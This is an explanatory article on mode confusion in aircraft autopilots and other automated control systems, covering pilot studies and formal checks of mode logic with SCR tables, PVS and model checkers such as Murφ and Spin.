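Eye tracking can show that a pilot probably missed something, but looking at a display doesn't prove that the pilot understood it. Mumaw and Billman point out that people can look at a display while thinking about a radio call or their holiday, and can overlook even an obvious change if they don't expect it. They consider the correct control action the best evidence of awareness, and by that standard 16 of the 20 pilots failed the altitude event.

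### How practice simplifies a mental model

Some of these gaps may come from experience. Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, proposed that everyday flying simplifies what pilots learned in training. In his account, pilots forget a condition that is almost always met because they rarely see what happens without it. They also merge similar rules, so they treat what is true of most modes in a group as true of all of them.

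Suppose an autopilot has DESCEND and APPROACH buttons, each of which starts a descent only if the selected altitude is below the aircraft.

| Stage | The pilot's rule |
|---|---|
| After training | DESCEND starts a descent if the selected altitude is below the aircraft |
| After 500 ordinary flights | DESCEND starts a descent |
| After merging similar rules | DESCEND and APPROACH both start a descent |

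The shorter rules are easier to remember and have been right 500 times. But on the next flight, the selected altitude is above the aircraft, and the aircraft does not descend when the pilot presses APPROACH.

Something very similar happened in Sarter and Woods's simulator, where five of the 14 experienced pilots and three of the six trainees engaged approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude, and were surprised that the aircraft did not descend. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008) described what looks like a merged rule. Some pilots believed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan, but only some of them do.

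Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, apply the idea to the speed protection on early Airbus A320s. If an aircraft descending in vertical speed mode went too fast, the autopilot switched to a mode that flew towards the selected altitude and prioritized controlling speed. The selected altitude was nearly always below the aircraft, so the descent continued at a safer speed.

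Late in an approach, however, crews set the selected altitude to the one they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, which could be above the aircraft. If they then extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed dropped, the protection activated, and the aircraft began to climb. This happened several times in airline service. Most pilots would never see the protection activate. To anticipate the climb, they would have had to connect the flaps, the speed limit and an altitude they had selected for a different purpose.

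Javaux also asked how much a pilot can safely forget. He had seven Airbus instructors and test pilots consider 268 possible mode changes on the A340 and rate, from 1 to 4, how important it was to know each condition for a change. For engaging both autopilots together, they rated pressing the two buttons at nearly 4 and the limit on bank angle at 1.5, so a pilot could apparently safely forget the bank limit. But the experts disagreed widely about some mode changes. They also worked from incidents they remembered, and missed the trap in the A320's speed protection.

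Javaux's account fits these cases well, but the simulator results do not confirm that practice makes pilots forget rare conditions. If it did, pilots fresh from training should know those conditions better than experienced pilots do. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three tasks, and the experienced pilots did better on all three. With only six trainees, this is weak evidence either way, and the trainees may never have learned the rare conditions. A study would have to follow the same pilots for several years to distinguish forgetting from never having learned.

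### A cause or a label?

*Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, by Sathya Silva and R. John Hansman of MIT, defines divergence as a mismatch between what the operator assumes and what the system is doing that is large enough to affect the outcome. Silva examined eleven accidents involving mode confusion. Eight concerned the autothrottle, including the 2013 accident at San Francisco. The other three concerned other automation and ended with an aircraft under control flying into the ground. Because Silva selected accidents that involved mode confusion, eight out of eleven is not an estimate of how often autothrottles cause it.

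This definition includes the outcome, so the same mistaken belief may count as divergence on a flight that crashes but not on one that lands safely. This raises the suspicion that investigators diagnose mode confusion only once they know how the flight ended. There is also no agreed way to detect it independently. Thomas, Kwon and Landry (2015), in *Identifying Mode Confusion in Recorded Aircraft Data*, found that confused pilots made control inputs that opposed the automation, but concluded that a general marker would need more experiments. Pilots who deliberately override the autopilot also make opposing inputs, so the inputs alone do not show what a pilot believed.

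Some evidence supports Hourizi and Johnson's objection that the real cause is a "knowledge gap" in what crews perceive. Pilots in Björklund's study never looked at 40 per cent of mode changes. Mumaw and Billman cite an industry review of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost awareness of the aircraft's state. In all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand.

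The nine pilots who looked at the altitude mode and did nothing are harder to fit into this account. Hourizi and Johnson could answer that pilots can look at a mode without perceiving it. But pilots also showed gaps in their knowledge of such modes on the test after the flight, and seeing a mode's name more clearly does not help a pilot who doesn't know that the mode cancels the descent.

Bredereke and Lankenau reply with a stricter definition, under which mode confusion exists if the machine, as the user senses it, can do something that the user's mental model rules out, or can fail to do something that the model requires. An analyst can check this before anyone has used the machine, so identifying mode confusion does not depend on an accident having happened. A pilot who knows that she cannot predict whether the aircraft will level off is not confused under this definition, because neither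 outcome contradicts her model.

This answers the objection about hindsight well for designs, because it turns a vague diagnosis into something an engineer can test. It helps accident investigators less, because they still have to guess what a particular crew believed.

### What might help

Training is the remedy airlines can apply soonest. In 2000, Mumaw complained that courses taught pilots how to operate the modes but neglected why each one exists and when to use it, leaving them to learn the rest on the job. An FAA advisory committee, ACT ARC, later recommended that pilots show that they can select, interpret and anticipate modes.

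Sarter and Woods's results suggest that ordinary practice can cure mistakes that pilots soon notice. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once but forgot to activate a mode that would follow it, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so. A pilot who makes this mistake soon sees that the aircraft has failed to turn or descend, and learns from it. Ordinary flights don't teach pilots about rare conditions in this way, so an airline would have to stage those conditions in a simulator, and repeat them if Javaux is right about forgetting. Few studies have tested such training directly. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, assessed pilots before and after a course on monitoring. This is the right design, but they assessed how pilots monitored the flight path, not what they knew about modes.

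Mumaw also wanted better displays. He expected them to take longer, and argued that they would improve safety only if manufacturers put them into aircraft already in production as well as new designs. One idea is to move the mode display to where pilots will see it. In *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, Li, White and colleagues compared the usual position with one on the glareshield, the ledge below the windscreen. Their 19 participants included private pilots and aerospace engineers, so the experiment is only a rough guide to airline crews. Moving the display would do little for pilots who see a mode's name but don't know what it implies. They would need a display that shows the consequence, for example that the aircraft will stay level when it reaches the planned descent point.

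Sounds and touch can alert a pilot who is looking elsewhere. Sarter and Woods recommended investigating both, partly because designers had removed cues that older cockpits provided incidentally, such as throttles that moved with the engine power. They cited research on computer interfaces and admitted that the field had barely begun the work needed to give designers practical advice. A sound can signal a mode change, but like a light, it helps only if the pilot knows what the change means.

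Reducing the number of modes and automatic mode changes does not depend on the pilot's memory or attention. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, vertical and lateral control, according to AeroSafety World. Airbus offered airlines a change to the A320 so that, when the aircraft went too fast, the autopilot stayed in vertical speed mode and reduced the rate of descent. The change made the unexpected climb impossible. This is stronger evidence than any of the display or training studies provide, although it covers only one problem.

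Removing whole modes would give pilots less to learn but might give them more work at a bad moment. Experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's study chose different modes for different situations. They used simple ones near the ground, where they had little time to type, and vertical navigation at high altitude.

### Nuclear plants and military crews

Similar problems seem to occur in nuclear control rooms as well as airliners. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 events that Chinese nuclear plants reported between 2021 and 2025. About 43 per cent involved a problem with the interface, such as a misleading label or layout. The odds that staff had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events as in the rest. Some cases resemble mode confusion, because a procedure step was written for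 one state of the interface while the operator perceived another.

The comparison is limited because the researchers counted interface problems of all kinds, and only in events serious enough to report, so they could not measure how often a confusing interface causes trouble in normal operation. They also ran a simulator check, in which confusion over the meaning of labels and displays accounted for 27.3 per cent of the errors that the interface caused.

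Airline results should apply best to military transport and tanker crews, who often fly versions of airliners with similar autopilots. Olson, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, notes that flight computers and automated controllers made it possible to remove the navigator and flight engineer, which also leaves fewer people to notice a wrong mode. The exact percentages may not apply to these crews, because they come from particular aircraft, small samples and airline training.

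The general findings about memory and attention probably also apply to weapon crews, but watching the system's behavior would not protect them as it does pilots. Pilots watch height and speed more than the mode display, which often works because a wrong mode eventually affects the aircraft's path. A missile battery in automatic mode may behave exactly as it would in semi-automatic mode until it fires. Its crew has no warning like a falling airspeed, so it depends much more on the mode display and on remembering who set the mode.

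## Checking the mode logic of aircraft and weapon software by machine

An engineer can find many faults in a system's modes from a description of the machine alone, without considering the operator's mental model. If a specification gives no result for pressing a button in some mode, or gives two different results, training cannot teach the operator what the button does. Other faults depend on what the system is for, such as letting a valve open at a dangerous pressure.

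### Modes written as tables

In 1978, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory devised a method called Software Cost Reduction (SCR) for specifying the flight program of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. An SCR specification lists the quantities the software monitors and those it controls, and uses tables to define how the controlled quantities depend on the monitored ones. To keep the tables short, the engineer defines a long condition once as a mode and then uses the mode's name in each table.

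*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) explains the tables using a simplified cooling system for a nuclear reactor. The software injects coolant when the water pressure is too low, unless the operator has blocked the injection. One table defines the modes.

| Current mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Pressure rises to the lower limit | Permitted |
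| Permitted | Pressure rises to the upper limit | High |
| Permitted | Pressure falls below the lower limit | Too low |
| High | Pressure falls below the upper limit | Permitted |

These modes are already an abstraction, since they reduce 2,001 possible pressures to three. A second table defines the output.

| Mode | Injection is off if | Injection is on if |
|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | Always | Never |
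| Too low | The operator has blocked it | The operator has not blocked it |

In each row of the second table, the conditions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ must cover every situation, so "c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ" must always be true. If it isn't, the row has a *missing case*, a situation for which the specification gives no result. No two conditions in a row may hold at once, so "c₁ and c₂", like the conjunction of any other pair, must always be false. Otherwise the row is *nondeterministic*, meaning that the specification allows two different results in the same situation.

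Suppose someone typing the last row mistakenly puts "the operator has blocked it" in both cells. The specification then has both faults, because it requires the injection to be both off and on when the operator has blocked it, and neither when the operator has not.

Tables of events need slightly more work, because an event involves two moments. "The operator turns Block on while Reset is off" means that Block was off before, is on afterwards, and Reset was off before. Heitmeyer and her co-authors give a faulty table in which this event blocks the injection, while turning on *either* switch removes the block. To see whether the two entries overlap, a program asks whether both events can happen in the same step. There are two ways this might occur:

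- The operator turns on Block and Reset together. SCR excludes this by assuming that only one input changes at a time.
- The operator turns on Block alone, with Reset off. Nothing excludes this, so the entries overlap.

An operator who turns on Block to stop the injection therefore cannot know from this specification whether it will stop.

A checking program also needs some background facts. For example, the two "permitted" rows in the first table would overlap if the pressure could reach the upper limit and fall below the lower one in the same step. This is impossible because the upper limit is higher than the lower one, but the program can't rule it out unless its input includes that fact.

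### What two review teams missed

The laboratory wrote a program to make these checks and tried it on a revised specification of the A-7's flight software. Two teams had already reviewed the specification, one made up of computer scientists from the laboratory, including Labaw, and the other of the Navy engineers who maintained the software.

The program first checked 36 tables of outputs, with 98 rows in total, and reported 19 errors. Two were false alarms, which the researchers resolved by hand using information that the program lacked. The other 17 were genuine missing cases. Nine of them occurred because the tables gave no result for the third value of a variable called Slewing. Three more occurred because the number of steering phases went from three to four when the document was revised, but nobody updated all the tables. A reviewer could easily miss these gaps, because the list of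 a variable's possible values was elsewhere in the document or absent.

The program then checked the three tables of mode changes, which had 48 modes and 700 rows. Two rows conflict if they start in the same mode, lead to different modes and can apply to the same event. The program compared 4,319 pairs of rows and found 57 conflicts, 54 of them in the table for weapon modes.

One of the other three concerned navigation. Suppose the aircraft is in inertial mode, between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude, when its Doppler equipment becomes available. If an alignment stage is incomplete, the pilot has not entered the present position, and a selector is in a particular setting, the specification allows a change to either airborne alignment or Doppler inertial mode. A reviewer would have had to combine all these conditions to notice the conflict, and the full table was more than 14 pages long.

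The entire check took 245 seconds on a 1990s workstation. Neither review team had found the 17 missing cases or the 57 overlaps. However, Heitmeyer and colleagues think a few of the overlaps are probably not errors, because some of the events may be impossible in practice.

These faults were in the specification and do not show that any A-7 behaved unpredictably, since the flight program had to do one thing or the other in each case. But a programmer or the writer of a pilot's manual could not tell from the specification which mode came next, and two people might have guessed differently. Many of the overlaps in the weapons table were already in the prose documents on which the specification was partly based. The original A-7 specification also left the weapon mode undefined when the pilot had not allocated a weapon. Stuart Faulk, who later refined the method, added a mode called "None" for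 this case.

Automatic checks like these also free reviewers for harder work. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, reviewers did similar checks by hand on documents weighing 40 kilograms. David Parnas, a pioneer of the tabular method, complained that this work distracted them from more difficult questions about safety.

The checks are fast because they examine small parts of a table separately and never follow a sequence of events. For the same reason, they cannot detect a danger that arises only after several well-defined steps.

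### A valve that could open at the wrong time

In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (1998), Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues applied model checking to a contractor's draft specification for a US military weapons control panel. Operators use the panel to monitor weapons and prepare them for launch, while a separate system determines when to launch. In slides from a later talk, *Modeling and Specifying Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Heitmeyer identifies the launcher as a torpedo tube.

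The specification had 258 variables, of which 108 were inputs, 90 were outputs and 60 were internal. It described four modes in prose (initialisation, monitor, operate and test), but most of its formulas did not refer to them. The researchers scanned the formulas into a computer and converted them into SCR tables. After they removed duplicates and made other corrections, 233 variables remained.

The contractor had also listed six safety rules. One of them prohibited the launcher's vent valve from opening unless the pressure difference between the weapon and the launcher was safe. Two sensors, A and B, measured this difference in pounds per square inch (psi). With help from safety engineers, the researchers wrote the rule as a formula:

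valve starts to open ⇒ (7.7 < A < 15.3) or (7.7 < B < 15.3)

The arrow means "implies". Whenever the software commands the valve to open, at least one sensor must read between 7.7 and 15.3 at that moment. The formula refers to two successive states because the command must change from off in the first to on in the second.

The researchers then had to make the model small enough to search. They began with *slicing*, which removes every variable that cannot affect the rule. A program started with the three variables in the formula, which are the valve command and the two sensor readings. It added every variable needed to compute these, then every variable needed to compute those, until it found no more. It kept 55 variables and discarded over three-quarters of the specification. This can't change the result, because nothing in the discarded part affects the three variables in the formula.

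Even after slicing, the pressures were real numbers that could take infinitely many values. But the software mostly compared them with fixed limits. If no limit lies between 16 psi and 20 psi, the software behaves the same way at both, so one interval can represent them. The researchers collected the limits from the tables and the safety rule and used them to divide each sensor's range into seven intervals.

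| Interval | Reading in psi | Safe to open the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.8 | No |
| 1 | 1.8 to 7.7 | No |
| 2 | Above 7.7, up to 9.2 | Yes |
| 3 | Between 9.2 and 14.8 | Yes |
| 4 | From 14.8 to just below 15.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 15.3 to 21.0 | No |
| 6 | Above 21.0 | No |

The limits of 1.8 and 21.0 came from the software's test for a failed sensor, and the limits of 9.2 and 14.8 came from its control of pressurisation. The two sensors now had 49 possible combinations of readings instead of infinitely many.

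An abstraction that cannot hide a violation of the rule, like Rushby's simplified autopilot, is called *sound*. One that also raises no false alarms is *complete*. Slicing is both sound and complete. Replacing numbers with intervals is sound, and is also complete if, for example, a reading can move between any two values in an interval without leaving it.

One calculation did not fit this scheme because the software chose between the sensors partly by the difference between their readings, and intervals do not preserve differences. Two readings in interval 5 might be equal or 5.7 psi apart. In such cases, the researchers allowed either sensor to be selected in the model. This kept the abstraction sound but meant that a counterexample might be a false alarm.

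Spin, a model checker from Bell Labs, found a violation in the reduced model in less than 30 seconds. Its counterexample had five events. In two of them, the pressure readings moved one after the other into interval 5. Between these two events, another sensor reported that the vent valve was open when it was closed. By the end of the sequence, the software had commanded the valve to open although neither pressure reading was safe.

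To rule out a false alarm, the researchers replaced "interval 5" with a reading of 18 psi and ran the same five events through a simulator of the full specification. The simulator reported the same violation, and safety engineers who knew the panel confirmed that it was real. Spin also found other violations of the rule. Some required the valve sensor and both pressure sensors to fail, which is improbable, but the more likely ones required only the valve sensor to fail while the pressure was unsafe.

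Converting the specification, correcting it and finding the violation took slightly more than one person-week. The error could have reached the finished software if programmers had followed the specification faithfully. The result does not show that a valve ever opened at the wrong time, because the specification was a draft and the contractor had not finished the program. A clean result would have meant less than this violation. Heitmeyer and colleagues consider model checking better at finding errors in large specifications than at proving that none remain, and suggest trying a theorem prover after the model checker stops finding faults.

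### A light that can hide the mode

All six safety rules relate the panel's inputs to its outputs, and none covers the operator's beliefs. The study therefore tested whether the software was safe, not whether operators would know which mode it was in. In one of the tables that the researchers print to explain their notation, the light for test mode also depends on a lamp-check switch, so an operator may not be able to tell from the light alone whether the panel is in test mode.

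| Lamp-check switch | Panel in test mode? | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | No | Off |
| Down | Yes | Flashing |
| Up | No | On |
| Up | Yes | On |

Every combination in the table gives exactly one result, so the table has no missing cases and is deterministic. But when the switch is up, the light is on whether or not the panel is in test mode, so the operator cannot tell the difference from the light.

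This may be harmless, since a lamp check exists to show that the bulbs work, and an operator who has just moved the switch knows why the lights are on. But the table sets no limit on how long the switch may stay up. The same switch also turns on the warning for low hydraulic pressure, so an operator who forgets the switch is up loses that indication too. The researchers did not report any of this as a fault, and their rules could not have revealed it. An analyst would have needed a rule that compares what the light shows in test mode with what it shows outside it.

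The description of the light was also an abstraction. The contractor had treated it as either on or off, driven by a flasher circuit. The researchers used three values instead (off, on and flashing) because they found the required behaviour clearer that way. In the contractor's version, the dark moment between two flashes is indistinguishable from a light that is off. A check of the display would report that this hides the mode, although a person watching for a second or two can see the light flash. An abstraction that is adequate for checking a valve may therefore be wrong for checking what an operator can see.

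### Flight guidance and deliberately false claims

Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins also tried the SCR tools, on the specification of a flight guidance system, which calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll to follow its intended path. They found 24 errors, many of them serious. According to Heitmeyer (1998), in *Using the SCR Toolset to Specify Software Requirements*, they found a third of the errors while writing the tables, a third with the consistency checker and a third through simulation. Having to write the behaviour down exactly therefore exposed many of the errors before any automatic analysis.

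Rockwell Collins and NASA then looked for features on Leveson's list in the mode logic of such a system. The system was a simplified composite of several real ones and did not represent any aircraft in service. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) describes the project's two complementary methods. The first was a working model connected to a cockpit mock-up, where pilots and designers could press buttons and watch the modes change. The second was mathematical analysis with the theorem prover PVS.

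Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, looked for indirect mode transitions by trying to prove that, in every valid state, the mode changes only when the crew does something. They knew this claim was false. PVS split it into cases and proved those it could, leaving the cases in which the claim might fail.

In one such case, if the aircraft exceeded its speed limit while the flight director was off, the system turned the flight director on and activated the roll and pitch modes. The researchers planned to replace pitch mode with flight level change in the finished design. An analyst would then have to repeat the proof, because any revision of the mode logic can add or remove exceptions.

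They looked for ignored inputs in the same way, by trying to prove that every crew action changes some mode. The proof failed, in one case because turning a wheel for pitch and vertical speed changed no mode. "Ignored" here means only that no mode changes, so a control that adjusts a target without changing the mode would also count, even though a pilot might find it perfectly clear.

The printed formula for this second claim contains an extra "not", so it literally means that a crew action *never* changes the mode. This may be only a misprint, since the surrounding text explains the intended claim correctly. But a theorem prover would work on the formula as written, so a proof would not establish the intended claim. Butler and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can guarantee that analysts have thought of every property they need or stated each one correctly.

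They could also prove some claims, such as that pressing the heading switch always turned heading mode on or off. By then they had identified more than 50 important properties of the mode logic, some of which they noticed only while trying to prove others.

But mode logic is only part of an autopilot. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test flight with a simulated engine failure. The autopilot had unexpectedly switched to its altitude-capture mode, the only mode without pitch protection. A model that contained only the mode changes could reveal the unexpected switch but not the missing protection. Butler and his co-authors concluded that future models would have to include the control laws, the calculations that steer the aircraft.

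### Three model checkers on one autopilot

Because a failed proof can be hard to read, Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, modelled the flight guidance logic again using three model checkers, Murφ, SMV and Spin. The model included seven lateral and vertical modes and the flight director, and the crew, sensors and other equipment could send it 14 events. It could reach only 242 states from its starting state. Any of the 14 events could occur in each state, which gave 3,388 transitions to check.

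They used counterexamples to build a list of exceptions. They began with the claim that no crew input is ignored, and the model checker returned a sequence of events that violated it. They found the cause, added it to the claim as a permitted exception and ran the model checker again. When it found no more violations, the list covered every ignored input in the model. They did the same for indirect mode transitions.

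All three tools could do the job, but each had different strengths.

| Tool | Search time | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murφ | Under 2 seconds | Its language is close to ordinary programming | The model has to store the previous modes |
| SMV | Just over half a second | A rule can refer directly to the next state | Its language is closer to hardware design |
| Spin | Under 2 seconds | It can replay a counterexample and highlight the relevant line | It crashed on the two claims that failed, though it still saved the counterexamples |

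Engineers need to understand a counterexample before they can fix the design, so Spin's replay may be more useful than a search that finishes a second sooner. The search times are a poor guide to larger systems, because 242 states are very few. A NASA contractor had earlier tried Spin on a variant of the same system and failed because there were too many states to search. Lüttgen and Carreno suspected that the main cause was how the contractor had built the model, which would mean that skill in abstraction mattered more than the choice of tool.

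They also found that the condition for ignored inputs in the earlier PVS work was too broad, covering situations that did not cause mode confusion. This finding bears on a later disagreement about how thorough that work was. Butler and his co-authors maintained that a failed proof reveals every condition under which a claim is false. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, objected that the researchers had identified the conditions by hand, with no guarantee of finding them all.

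If PVS proves every other case, the unproved cases must contain all the failures, although some of those cases may be impossible in practice. But a person still has to turn them into a list of design problems, and can make mistakes. The mistake Lüttgen and Carreno found was including too much in the list, which wastes engineers' time but does not hide a fault.

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl later searched a flight guidance system for the kinds of design features on Leveson's list. Byrnes and Sturton credit them with an exhaustive list of possible flaws, but note that the work used an interactive proof checker, so a person had to guide part of it.

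### Gaps in a standard for cruise control

Byrnes and Sturton wanted an exhaustive, fully automatic search. They applied their method to the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the car in front. Their model had seven modes: off, standby, speed control, following, hold, override and error. The system enters hold when the car in front stops, and override when the driver presses the accelerator.

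For three of their four properties, the researchers ran two copies of the model. Both copies started in the same mode, and a program searched for ways they could end up in different modes. These three properties differ in what else must be the same in both copies. If the next mode can differ even when everything else is the same, the specification is nondeterministic. If it differs only because of something the driver cannot see, such as a timer, the system behaves inconsistently from the driver's point of view. The researchers checked the fourth property, that the mode never changes without a driver input, on a single copy.

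| Property | Requirement | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The current mode, all inputs and all internal variables fix the next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The current mode, all inputs and the visible speed fix the next mode | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | The current mode and the driver's input fix the next mode | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | The mode stays the same unless the driver acts | 24 | 18 |
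| Total | | 116 | 62 |

The first three properties become progressively stricter, and the researchers counted each violation only once.

The researchers traced all 116 violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. For example, a driver might press "cancel" just as the car in front slows down. Pressing "cancel" should put the system in standby, and the slowing car should put it in following mode, but the standard does not specify which takes priority. If the system enters following mode, the car keeps driving itself after the driver has tried to take over. The researchers proposed that errors should take priority over driver inputs, and driver inputs over everything else.

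Some violations are intended behaviour. Adaptive cruise control exists mainly to switch automatically between speed control and following, just as pilots want an autopilot to level off without their confirmation. A standard can also be nondeterministic without making any particular car unpredictable, because each manufacturer has to choose one behaviour. The driver most at risk is one who has learned how one car behaves and then drives another that implements the same standard differently.

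Byrnes and Sturton simulated a confused driver to decide which violations were dangerous. A table gave the driver's action for each mode they might believe the car was in. For example, if the car in front slows down, a driver who believes their own car is in following mode does nothing, while one who believes it is in standby brakes. The simulated driver always noticed the mistake and corrected it after 1.5 seconds.

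The researchers put this driver in eight situations. The driver was either going straight or changing lanes, and the cars in front and behind were each either speeding up or slowing down. Another program, dReach, calculated the cars' motion from equations and looked for collisions. It compared the starting conditions from which a confused driver avoided a crash with those from which an unconfused driver did. If the confused driver could avoid a crash from fewer starting conditions, the researchers classed the violation as potentially dangerous.

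This is a better guide to priorities than a list of violations alone, but the figure of 62 depends heavily on the assumptions. The cars started only 4.5 metres apart, which a car at 30 metres per second covers in 0.15 seconds. With wider gaps, fewer violations would probably have led to a crash. The researchers took the 1.5-second delay from experiments, but the driver's actions from their own table.

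The number of violations also depends on how analysts write the model. A poster from the previous year, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019), reported 23 violations of determinism, half the later figure, and 52 violations of interface properties. Analysts therefore cannot use the total of 116 to compare this standard with another. The seven ambiguities are more useful, because the people who write the standard can correct each one.

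Byrnes and Sturton recommended changing the standard's wording for four of the ambiguities and relying on the car's display for the other three. One of those three concerns hold mode. If the car in front stays stopped for longer than a set time, the system changes from hold to standby. The driver, who did not cause the change and cannot see the timer, may still expect the car to move off by itself when the traffic does.

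## Comparing the machine with the operator's mental model

A search of the mode logic can find a mode that changes without a command, but it doesn't show whether the change would surprise the operator. Rushby's method, which compares the machine with the operator's mental model side by side, is meant to detect such surprises. He worked it out using the case of the MD-88 crew that climbed through its assigned altitude in a NASA simulator.

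### A climb through 5,000 feet

In the NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The researchers saw five departures from an assigned altitude, and Everett Palmer of NASA described this one in detail. The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to climb to 5,000.

| When | Captain | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
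| Start of the climb | Dials in 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Arms altitude capture and climbs in vertical speed mode |
| Passing 4,000 feet | Presses the airspeed button | Climbs at whatever rate keeps the set airspeed, with capture still armed |
| Three seconds later | | Starts levelling off and disarms capture |
| A tenth of a second later | Turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Returns to vertical speed mode, with nothing armed |
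| Passing 5,000 feet | Says "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm" and presses altitude hold | Levels off at about 5,500 feet |

The captain's diagnosis was wrong. Capture had armed, and the autopilot had disarmed it when starting to level off. If he had turned the wheel a few seconds earlier, he would only have changed the rate of climb. Nobody can read a display and react to it in a tenth of a second, so capture was almost certainly still armed when he decided to turn the wheel.

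### Two machines and six events

Rushby reduces the autopilot to two variables. *Pitch mode* has four possible values (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling and hold), and *capture armed* is true or false. He leaves out the dials and the numerical values of speed and altitude.

The mental model is simpler still. The pilot believes that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and that capture determines whether the climb has a limit. Once she arms capture, she expects it to last until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or she cancels it. She may know that the autopilot has a levelling mode, but she regards it as a detail of how capture works. One variable, *ideal capture*, records whether she thinks the climb has a limit.

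Six rules then describe everything that can happen, in any order.

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on ideal capture |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects airspeed | Pitch mode becomes airspeed | None |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | None |
| Pilot selects hold | Pitch mode becomes hold | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture arms if it was off and disarms if it was on | Flips in the same way |
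| Aircraft gets near the altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes levelling and capture disarms | None |
| Aircraft arrives at the altitude | If pitch mode is levelling or capture is armed, pitch mode becomes hold and capture disarms | Becomes false |

The autopilot will stop the climb in two situations, when capture is armed and when it is already levelling off. The mental model agrees with the autopilot if this invariant holds in every reachable state:

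ideal capture = (capture armed or pitch mode is levelling)

The model checker Murφ found a violation after three events.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Will the autopilot stop the climb? | Ideal capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | False |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | True |
| Aircraft gets near | Levelling | No | Yes | True |
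| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **True** |

The fault in the simulator incident does not depend on the airspeed button. Rushby and colleagues explain it with state diagrams. If the analyst merges the two states in which the autopilot will stop the climb, the result should match the pilot's single idea of an active capture. But selecting vertical speed in the merged state keeps or removes the limit on the climb depending on whether levelling has begun, a distinction the pilot's model does not make.

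Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, built his own Murφ model of the pilot, autopilot and aircraft, and his check failed on the same sequence of events that the simulator had recorded. Everyone involved knew about the incident before writing the models, so neither result is a prediction. The attempts to repair the autopilot are better evidence for the method, because in those the search found problems that nobody had reported.

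### Three attempts at a repair

Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already analysed the case in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. They specified the autopilot's outward behaviour and searched the specification by hand for features that tend to cause mistakes, rather than comparing two state machines. They found the indirect mode transition into levelling and its confusing interaction with capture. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the altitude and the autopilot entered hold mode.

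Rushby translated this repair into his own model with two changes. Capture no longer disarms when levelling begins, and it now disarms whenever the pitch mode becomes hold. The repair removes the original surprise, but Murφ found another that takes two events. The pilot arms capture and then selects hold, perhaps because a controller has told her to stop climbing for a moment. Selecting hold disarms capture, but she still believes it is armed. When she resumes the climb, the autopilot will not level off at the altitude she set.

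Leveson and Palmer's specification had the same problem, which their hand analysis had not reported. They had warned, though, that the repair might conflict with other goals and might make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between pitch modes. A careful reader could have found the new fault in a model this small, but the search found it without anyone having to think of selecting hold.

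Rushby then supposed that hold should only suspend capture, and he removed the disarming from that rule. Murφ found a third surprise, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft starts levelling off near the limit, and she presses the capture button again to cancel the limit. This disarms capture, but the aircraft goes on levelling off, so this time it stops climbing when she expects it to continue. The original design had a worse version of the same fault, in which the second press armed capture again when she meant to cancel it.

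Rushby saw no obvious best answer and, for simplicity, made the capture button do nothing during levelling. With that change, Murφ explored seven states and found no more violations. Capture can be armed or not in each of the vertical speed, airspeed and hold modes, and is always armed in levelling mode. If the captain in Palmer's incident turned his wheel under the revised design, he would change the rate of climb and capture would stay armed. The model does not show whether an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute would still have room to level off.

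The last change also altered the mental model. The rule for the capture button updates the autopilot and ideal capture together, so when Rushby blocked the rule during levelling, he blocked both updates. The simulated pilot therefore never makes the mistake of pressing the button when it has no effect and thinking she has cancelled the limit. To avoid that mistake, a real pilot would need to know when levelling has begun, which is the detail her mental model was supposed to leave out. If the autopilot ignored the press but ideal capture still changed, the invariant would fail again.

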